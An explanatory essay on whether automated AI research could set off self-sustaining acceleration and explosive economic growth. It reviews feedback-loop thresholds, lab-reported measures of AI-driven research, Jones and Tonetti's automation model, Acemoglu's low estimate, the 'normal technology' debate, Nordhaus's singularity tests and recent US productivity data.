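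Two fields can speed up together even if each would fade alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when this happens. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.3%. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because a 1% improvement speeds up research in the same field by less than 1%. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.3. The two fields still accelerate together, because the product of their effects on each other (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is larger than the product of their shortfalls (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

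The chance of an acceleration therefore depends on how many fields are included. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgments, and they draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they add little independent support to the simulation. The loops with better odds are also slower. A company can use better software almost immediately, but new chips may need years of manufacturing and construction. The six years also start only when software research is fully automated, and nobody knows when that will be.

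### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress is already in a self-sustaining acceleration, which means that it speeds itself up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. In their model, better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and that effort finds better software. A 1% improvement has to come back as an improvement of more than 1%. They write the condition as a product of three numbers:

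$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first number is the returns to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency ($g_A$) divided by the growth rate of research effort ($g_R$). It is set at 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year.

The last, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale, and get 6.5. At that value, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

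The middle number, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much research effort rises with each extra point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 extra points double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if its research was 15% more productive with the new version than with the old one.

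They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI tools helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

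The data behind this estimate are weak. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own guess, taken from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes staff productivity, and staff are only one part of research. The researchers cite an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If that share holds for research effort as a whole, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total effort only about 1.6 times, and the estimate of 9% per point falls to 3%.

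But a recent rise might not show in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the average over those nine would have reached the 15% threshold. That threshold assumes that the returns to research equal 1. With the estimate of 1.89 for language models, it drops to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it is getting stronger and could reach that point soon. Their view that it is not yet strong enough is reasonable, mainly because the survey figure very probably overstates the gain. Chan and colleagues go further, writing that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but these data are too rough to show how close they are.

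### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish several measures of how much research their systems do. Most of the measurements are their own.

| Measure | Reported figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI systems write | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems do with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
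| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times as many lines by mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running AI systems for coding | Grew 100-fold in about six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, with Anthropic's internal data |

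The first four measure how much companies use AI systems, not how much faster research goes. An engineer can add eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries.

The 26% figure is more informative. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI systems had taken it over. If that 26% of the work now took no staff time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could finish about 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be larger, because AI systems also help with work that people lead. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks or the ratings, so outsiders can't check the totals.

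METR's figure comes closest to measuring the effect on progress. According to Globaia, METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, using staff interviews and scores for unreleased models. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers. Doubling the pace is a large change, but the acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each new system makes research faster again.

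Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take a gain about ten times the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If METR is right that progress has already doubled, mostly because of AI, Redwood's guess looks closer, since nobody reports a fortyfold gain. But METR looked only at well-specified tasks, where AI systems probably help most.

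*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that outsiders may be unable to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. Almost all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Ord wants companies to report how long each round of training takes.

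### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI systems might become extremely good at AI research without becoming much better at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that improve AI software narrow capabilities and those that raise economic output broad ones. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only narrow capabilities. An AI system can quickly measure whether a change makes a program run faster, so it can test thousands of changes and learn from the results. It takes longer to learn whether a sales strategy works or a patient stays healthy.

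Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. Suppose that training a model has two steps that cost the same, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. If they make that step 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by about half, and further work on it saves almost nothing. Some steps can also be improved only so much. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

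METR found signs of such limits when it had AI systems try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The systems found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns on spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. However, METR's curve for the AI systems comes from a single run, and a newer system might get further before it stalls.

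Anthropic has some evidence that its systems are also improving at less mechanical parts of research. In its tests, Mythos Preview chose a better next step in a research project than human researchers did 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing research steps is still part of AI research, so this is little evidence about law, nursing or construction. Faster AI research could still affect such work if it produced a method that let AI systems learn new jobs from a few examples. Without a discovery of that kind, AI research could speed up many times over while the world economy grew at close to its usual rate.

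## Bottlenecks, adoption and the case for slow change

Economists who expect slow change give two reasons why faster AI research might do little for the economy. First, as some tasks become cheap, the tasks that still need people increasingly limit output. Second, firms take a long time to reorganise, even around tasks that machines can already do.

### Why spending moves to the tasks that need people

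In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen tried to explain why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. Meanwhile, factory workers had become far more productive, and their wages had risen. Musicians' pay had to rise too, or they would have left for other jobs, so concerts kept getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

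Automated tasks can take the role of the factories. Suppose that spending is initially split equally between tasks done by machines and tasks done by people, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Suppose also that machine output doubles every ten years while human output stays constant.

| Year | Machines' output | Total output | Share of spending on people's tasks | Yearly growth over the next decade |
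|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 133 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 160 | 80% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 8 | 178 | 89% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 16 | 188 | 94% | 0.3% |

The machines improve by 7% a year throughout, but growth fades because the improvement applies to an ever smaller share of spending.

Something similar can happen within a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were, and that they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a machine could do all their tasks. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and has more time to test a strategy or find out what the client wants.

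Automating more tasks counteracts the cost disease. When machines take over work that people used to do, spending on that work shifts back to machines, and their rapid improvement contributes more to growth again. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) modelled these opposing forces in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, AI could in principle replace people in finding ideas and send growth towards infinity, but the sectors that are hard to improve limit it. Which force is stronger depends on how fast automation spreads. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve at a task as they gather data on it, the spread of automation outweighs the cost disease when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and capital's share of income rises.

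### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure these forces in American data. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better at the task and the worker mostly doesn't. Growth in total factor productivity is then

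$$\text{baseline} + \text{capital's share of income} \times \text{machines' lead}$$

The baseline is how fast people get better at their own tasks, plus any general improvement, such as better products. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is at most −0.1% a year and the lead is at least 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the lead by capital's share, 0.35, and adding the baseline gives the actual productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

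The baseline of about zero is the surprising part. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. But automation leaves people with fewer tasks, so more workers are available for each one, and this raises output even if nobody gets better at anything. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the effect is $1/(1-\sigma)$, or 1.43, times the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. That share averaged 1.7%, so the effect was about 2.4% a year, which accounts for all of the growth. Jones and Tonetti find this believable. A graduate today who had no computer would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950. (The official figures they use already count the rise in education separately.)

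They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had still improved at their actual pace. By 2023, capital's share of income would have been almost nothing, instead of the actual 42%, and 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. For individual industries, they assume new automation stopped in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. Carmaking would have lost 57% of its growth, retail and software 50% each, and computer manufacturing 20%.

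The 87% figure applies only to this question. If automation means just the act of switching to a machine, its contribution in Jones and Tonetti's framework is zero. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that they put the contribution at around half in a February 2026 talk. The

answer depends on how much of a machine's later improvement we credit to the decision to use it. The experiment also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace with no new tasks to use them on, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would presumably have shifted.

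### Two simulated futures

The simulations project forward from 2020, in a model where automation leads to further automation. People spend part of output on research. The new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and there is more to spend on research.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
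| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not this century | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slow future, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people keep 3% of all tasks forever, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow future, the three paths look the same for 75 years and then diverge. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night,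 rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

The dates in the fast future are easy to misread because they assume that the whole economy began to improve like the computer industry in 2020 and was already growing at 4.2%, which it was not. The simulation shows how long the process takes once it has begun. Growth takes about 20 years to approach 10%, so if the change began in 2026, that would happen in the mid-2040s.

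Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call $\Phi$. They give an approximation:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{people's improvement} + \dfrac{\text{automation rate}}{1-\sigma}}{\text{growth of output}}$$

People improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%. At the whole economy's automation rate of 1.7%, $\Phi$ is about 1 (0.95 in the full model). At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, it is about 2. Growth settles at a steady rate if $\Phi$ is below 1 and goes to infinity if it is above 1. Even at the faster automation rate, growth takes almost 40 years to become infinite. A simple hyperbolic curve with the same $\Phi$ and starting growth would take 23 years, and weak links account for the difference.

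With $\Phi$ at 0.95, growth in the slow future rises very gradually toward 19% a year, but this long-run rate is sensitive to the parameters. If $\Phi$ were 0.90, the rate would be 9%. If $\sigma$ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, $\Phi$ would be about 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. The feedback was strong enough for an explosion in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version, but just below the threshold in the March version. The projections for the next few decades changed much less, with output in 2060 going from 19% above the old trend to 13% above it. The model is therefore a better guide to the next forty years than to the long run.

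### ChatGPT as a source of data

Jones and Tonetti base their case for a low elasticity, $\sigma$, on studies of capital and labour and on the falling share of income that goes to computers. The value they choose affects their account of past growth as well as their forecast. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 57% of later productivity growth if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but 134% if it is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen.

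The evidence for the automation rate is much weaker. No agency records what share of an economy's tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool review the literature on each industry. It first listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do. Then it estimated how far firms had automated each task in various years. The average estimate for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

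These numbers are less solid than they look. It is unclear what it means for "management of the factory", one of the suggested tasks, to be 35% automated. The instructions given to ChatGPT for carmaking refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. In January they warned in print that ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results.

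They tested what happens if the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported. Automation then explains only 1.2 points of the 2.3% growth per worker, and people's own improvement and general progress could account for as much as 1.1 points. The lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and for software it becomes negative. Machines may still have improved much faster, since these are lower bounds, but the data would no longer be evidence of this, and the claim that automation produced most past growth would lose its support.

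This weakness doesn't help the case for explosive growth. If past automation was slower than ChatGPT's figures suggest, the feedback in the model is probably weaker too, and future change would be slower.

In Jones's slides of May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13.0%, up from 9.6% in the March version, while the slow case barely changes. The blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13% to 2040 and gives the new elasticity as 0.2. A lower elasticity should by itself slow growth, so presumably other inputs changed as well.

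### Critics who expect faster automation

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's data, automation takes over a few per cent of the remaining tasks each year. The blogger thinks AI systems broke this pattern when they became able to apply what they learned on one task to another, and that data series ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show the change. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, after which the main bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than people.

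If the share of tasks left to people falls by a steady 1.7% a year, it halves in 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it halves in about 17. Bayesian Investor thinks nearly all the economically important tasks will be automated within about four years. His evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer and that robots show promising dexterity in research papers. The computer tasks are strong evidence about mental work. Extending the forecast to physical work such as wiring a house is mostly conjecture, and his forecast of 30% growth depends on it.

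Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, so nobody in it can concentrate on a bottleneck. This is a good objection, and the cost disease makes it stronger, because the reward for automating the tasks that still need people grows as spending moves to them. Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that AI might change how research works, although the model assumes it won't.

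Coey also suggests adding digital workers that firms can buy. That would change less than he implies, because machines in the model already replace workers completely at any task they can do. A digital worker would matter only if it could do tasks that other machines can't, which again depends on how fast automation spreads. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues did build a model with separate research fields, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

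People have announced a break in the pattern before. In the late 2010s, journalists and consultants widely reported that deep learning had begun an automation revolution. Hanson and Keller Scholl looked for one across all American jobs, examining the overall amount and pace of automation and the kinds of job affected. They didn't find one, as Hanson reported in *No Recent Automation Revolution* on Overcoming Bias. Their data predate ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI systems, but it illustrates that impressive demonstrations can come well before any change in ordinary work.

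### Acemoglu's small number

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate of what AI will do for productivity. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he applied Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the savings there:

- About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI. This draws on the study by Eloundou and colleagues.
- Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, which covers jobs such as inspecting products by camera.
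- AI saves 27% of labour costs in the tasks it affects, judging by early experiments on writing and customer service. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14%.

Multiplying 20%, 23% and 14% gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Including harder tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53%.

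Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied within weeks. They kept Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on each input differently, and estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. They also estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points if it matched the effect of electricity in the 1920s or computers around 2000.

Estimates can differ tenfold without a clash of theories, because small differences in their inputs multiply. If 43% of tasks are exposed, firms automate half of them and the saving is 31%, each input is a little more than double Acemoglu's, and the product is about ten times as large.

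Acemoglu relied on exposure figures and experiments that are now out of date. They reflect AI systems of 2022 and 2023, which could not carry out long tasks on their own. Computer vision was also a poor guide to adoption, because a firm had to pay to train a vision system for each use, which made it uneconomic for small firms. *AI and Scale* (2026) models this kind of automation and projects that only 23% of American firms will adopt it by 2035, though these are the large firms and employ 60% of workers. A general chatbot needs much less preparation for each new use, so the fixed cost should hold back fewer firms. Acemoglu also mostly left out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

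Acemoglu's forecast runs until 2034. National statistics could show that it was too low, but they could hardly confirm it, because an extra 0.07 points a year is too small to detect. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees the first signs of AI in revised American figures available by March 2026. If that reading holds up, Aghion and Bunel's estimate will look much more accurate than Acemoglu's. Neither estimate comes near a regime change, since even an extra 0.7 points a year for ten years would leave Americans about 7% richer than otherwise, which is a good decade by historical standards.

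### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that adoption is the slowest part of the process, whereas economists' models mostly treat it as automatic once a machine is cheap enough. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be as transformative, but over decades.

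"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as a better way to train language models. Companies then build applications, such as a tool that drafts medical notes. Finally, people and organisations adopt the applications and change how they work, which can require new training, new rules and new ideas about who is responsible for mistakes. Most AI news covers the first stage, but the economic effects come almost entirely from the last.

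Much of their evidence concerns decisions with serious consequences. Courts, insurers and welfare agencies that use software to predict people's behaviour still rely largely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also discuss a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals. Outside researchers found in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of cases. They also think test results mislead people about usefulness. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

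Earlier technologies spread slowly, which gives some support to the case for slow change. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, electricity did not overtake steam as the American economy's main source of power until 1920, nearly four decades after the first commercial power station, and electric light and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which completed a desert race in 2005 but still do only a small part of the world's driving more than 20 years later.

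Some economists have put numbers on the gap between what AI can do and what firms will use it for. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI is technically able to do 60% of tasks, then lowers this to 48% to account for the costs of checking its work, accepting legal liability and fitting it into existing systems. The 60% and the size of the reduction are both assumptions. If they are right, firms could still use AI for about half of all tasks.

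In a reply called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had picked unusually cautious institutions. Doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for a hospital or a firm to redesign anything. They also expected that sufficiently capable AI systems could handle much of their own adoption, as a good new employee learns how an office runs without anyone reorganizing it.

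The first point is right about how quickly people start to use AI, though a doctor looking something up in a chatbot does not reorganise a hospital. The second is more important, because the comparison with electricity depends on people having to do the reorganising, as they did when electric motors could not redesign the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a "ladder of generality", on which each new kind of method needs less human effort for each application. This reduction in effort shortens at least the second stage.

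AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption so far. Anthropic reports that AI systems already write most of its code. The company invents the methods, builds the applications and adopts them itself. A program that fails a test also harms nobody. Hospitals have none of these advantages, and most of the economy falls between the two.

In later writing, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" doesn't mean predictable or harmless. Jones also warns that weak links delay benefits but may bring harm sooner. A chain of 20 links can carry more only when every link is strong, but someone who breaks one link, for instance by using AI to hack a bank, can do great damage at once.

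### What each side needs to be right

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project on where they agreed. Both groups agreed that AI systems would behave like a normal technology until much stronger ones arrived. They also agreed that the result would not be normal if machines able to do nearly everything people do came into use within a decade. So they disagree largely about when such machines will come and how quickly people will hand work over to them.

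Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough estimate of how fast automation would have to proceed. If capital's share of income holds steady, income per person grows at the rate of people's own improvement plus 1.43 times the automation rate, which is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth of 10% a year would require an automation rate between 6 and 7%. Growth of 30% would require a rate of about 20%, which is twelve times the historical rate and five times the rate in the computer industry. If capital's share rose, the required rates would be somewhat higher.

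Automation at 20% a year would probably require one method that works on most of the remaining tasks, including physical ones. If nursing, wiring and negotiation need separate inventions, the slow view is likely to be right even if AI becomes excellent at everything done on a computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI won't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics can also be weak links. A general robot would help much less with these constraints.

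Slow adoption also depends on existing firms being safe from new ones. Gwern, in *‘tech economics’ directory*, observes that companies are organised around people, so they often add machines to procedures designed for people and gain little. He expects unused possibilities to accumulate as a result, and sometimes to be adopted suddenly, as in a crisis. A new firm can avoid reorganising by designing its work around machines from the start. Change could take a few years in fields such as software or bookkeeping, where new firms can undercut older ones. It is more likely to stay slow where they need a licence, a hospital contract or the trust of worried patients.

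## What the economic data show so far, and what forecasters and markets expect

A regime change would eventually appear in national statistics. If machines took over work fast enough to cause one, output per hour would grow faster and faster, a growing share of income would go to the owners of machines, and firms would put more of their investment into computing. Economists can look for these changes without judging how capable AI systems are.

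### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of this kind and applied them to the United States. He defined a singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20% a year, a somewhat lower bar than Davidson's 30%. The tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Output growth is

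$$g_Y=\alpha\,(g_A+g_K)+(1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of capital and labour, and $g_A$ is the rate at which capital improves in quality.

Suppose capital improves by 10% a year and its quantity grows by 3%, while the number of workers stays the same. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, output grows by 3.9% a year. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, it grows by 10.4%, and because some of that output becomes new capital, growth keeps rising.

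Whether capital's share of income, $\alpha$, rises depends on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If $\sigma$ is above 1, firms replace labour with machines as the machines improve, and capital's share approaches 100%. If $\sigma$ is below 1, capital's share shrinks and growth fades. Nordhaus ran a simulation with $\sigma$ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, and growth rose sharply after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, even though workers' share of income dwindled towards zero.

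The last column of the table adds official figures up to the third quarter of 2026 and results from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators last updated on 1 July 2026.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour ($\sigma$ above 1) | Ambiguous, since $\sigma$ is close to 1 | No regularly updated estimate |
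| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Still rising |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Stanford's researchers dropped this test |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive | Still rising |
| Unmeasured gains appear outside the computer industry | Negative | No regularly updated estimate |

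The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss much of what computers do. If so, firms that use computers should seem to become more productive for no apparent reason. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this in data up to 2014.

For the two positive tests, he extended the trend to see when capital's share of income would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. The share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, which gave a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Information capital was even further from dominating.

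We can repeat the first calculation with current data. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), labour's share of output in American business outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counts everything except pay as capital's share, which leaves 47%. At his rate of increase, that share would reach 80% in about 2097, close to the date calculated from data a decade older.

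Capital's share was rising long before today's AI systems existed, and Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the increase. The latest figures are also provisional. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) announced that labor's share had hit a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter. But 53.0% counted as the record low in November, so the bureau must have revised the earlier figure upwards.

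Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would speed up growth. Across 89 kinds of spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from those goods. This slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a mild case of Baumol's cost disease.

### Twelve indicators from Stanford

Stanford researchers, including Erik Brynjolfsson, kept three of Nordhaus's tests and expanded them into a list of 12 indicators. They left out two tests because nobody publishes timely data for them, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because they disagree with Nordhaus about its direction. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but once machines do most of the work, each unit of capital should produce more, so the ratio could fall.

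For each indicator, they use data up to 2019 to estimate how much it normally varies around its 2010 level, then check how unusual the past year was. A reading above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. In July 2026 they rated six indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

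Six of the 12 indicators reached the mild or strong range, whereas we would expect two or three to do so if they had only varied at random around their old levels. But the two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends from before 2019. The method compares each reading with a fixed level, so a steady trend will get the top rating if it lasts long enough. The researchers chose this deliberately because they consider a persistent trend to be evidence too, but it is weak evidence of a break.

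The indicator closest to the argument about manufactured workers is the share of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than labour, counted across its whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making the product, its parts and its materials without human workers. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century. So machines are not yet getting closer to reproducing themselves without people.

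### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that gains from AI were finally visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He thought firms were leaving the investment phase of the productivity J-curve and starting to benefit from their earlier reorganisation.

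Part of his evidence was a revision that cut the number of jobs employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, even as output kept growing at a healthy pace. But the revision removed only about a quarter of 1% of American jobs, so by itself it could add about 0.25 percentage points to productivity growth. The official productivity figures for 2025 later came in below his estimate.

The most recent quarter looks stronger, with output per hour rising at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output rose 3.7% and hours worked only 0.1%. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and the bureau revised the previous quarter's growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, about the average since 1947.

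A longer comparison is more encouraging. The Tribune reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. That has made output per hour nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the slower rate. The extra 0.7 percentage points a year are almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel expected from AI. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and the pandemic changed who worked and how, so AI can't be responsible for all of it.

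### Data centres and gains in use

AI can raise output when companies build data centres, because that spending counts as output, or when people use AI to get more done. Only gains from using AI would show that machines are beginning to take over work across the economy.

The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4% of the economy. This figure overstates the contribution because it doesn't subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that is for imported chips, American output rises by $40 million. Some of that output might have been produced anyway, because the workers and electricity could have gone to other projects.

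Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked workers how much time AI saved them. They estimated in 2025 that the savings could have raised American productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or a little under half a percentage point a year. This is closer to an upper limit than a measurement, because workers may misjudge the time they save and may not use it to do more work. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the growth in 2026 came from AI.

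The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite forecasts that these firms will spend roughly twice that in 2026. The increase alone would be more than 1% of American output.

Wachter and Wachter use this spending to infer what the firms expect, since the firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match. In their model, investment plans up to 2027 make sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. They then assume an even chance of another jump of the same size in each of two further years. If both happened, productivity would be about 20 times its starting level.

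These numbers are for one sector. If AI made up 2% of the economy, a 2.7-fold gain there would raise total output by about 2%. The firms presumably expect the sector to become much larger, and they could be wrong, as railway and telephone companies were in earlier investment booms.

### Firms and software developers

Since 2023 the US Census Bureau has regularly asked a sample of more than a million businesses whether they use AI. The share that said they used it to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. In late 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover use in any part of the business, and the share jumped to about 18% and has kept rising since.

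The new wording therefore raised the figure more than two years of adoption had. The survey also counts a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has reorganised around AI. It is good evidence that AI is spreading, but we can learn little from it about how much work AI systems do.

Software development is a better place to look for large effects, because AI systems are good at it and developers adopted them early. Two 2026 studies, by He and colleagues and by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that coding activity rose more than the number of finished releases. A weak link, meaning a step that AI speeds up less than the others, would produce this pattern. Suppose coding is 40% of the work behind a release, and testing, design and coordination are the rest. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the total work falls by 20%, and the same team can finish 25% more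 releases. If coding took no time at all, the team could still finish only two-thirds more.

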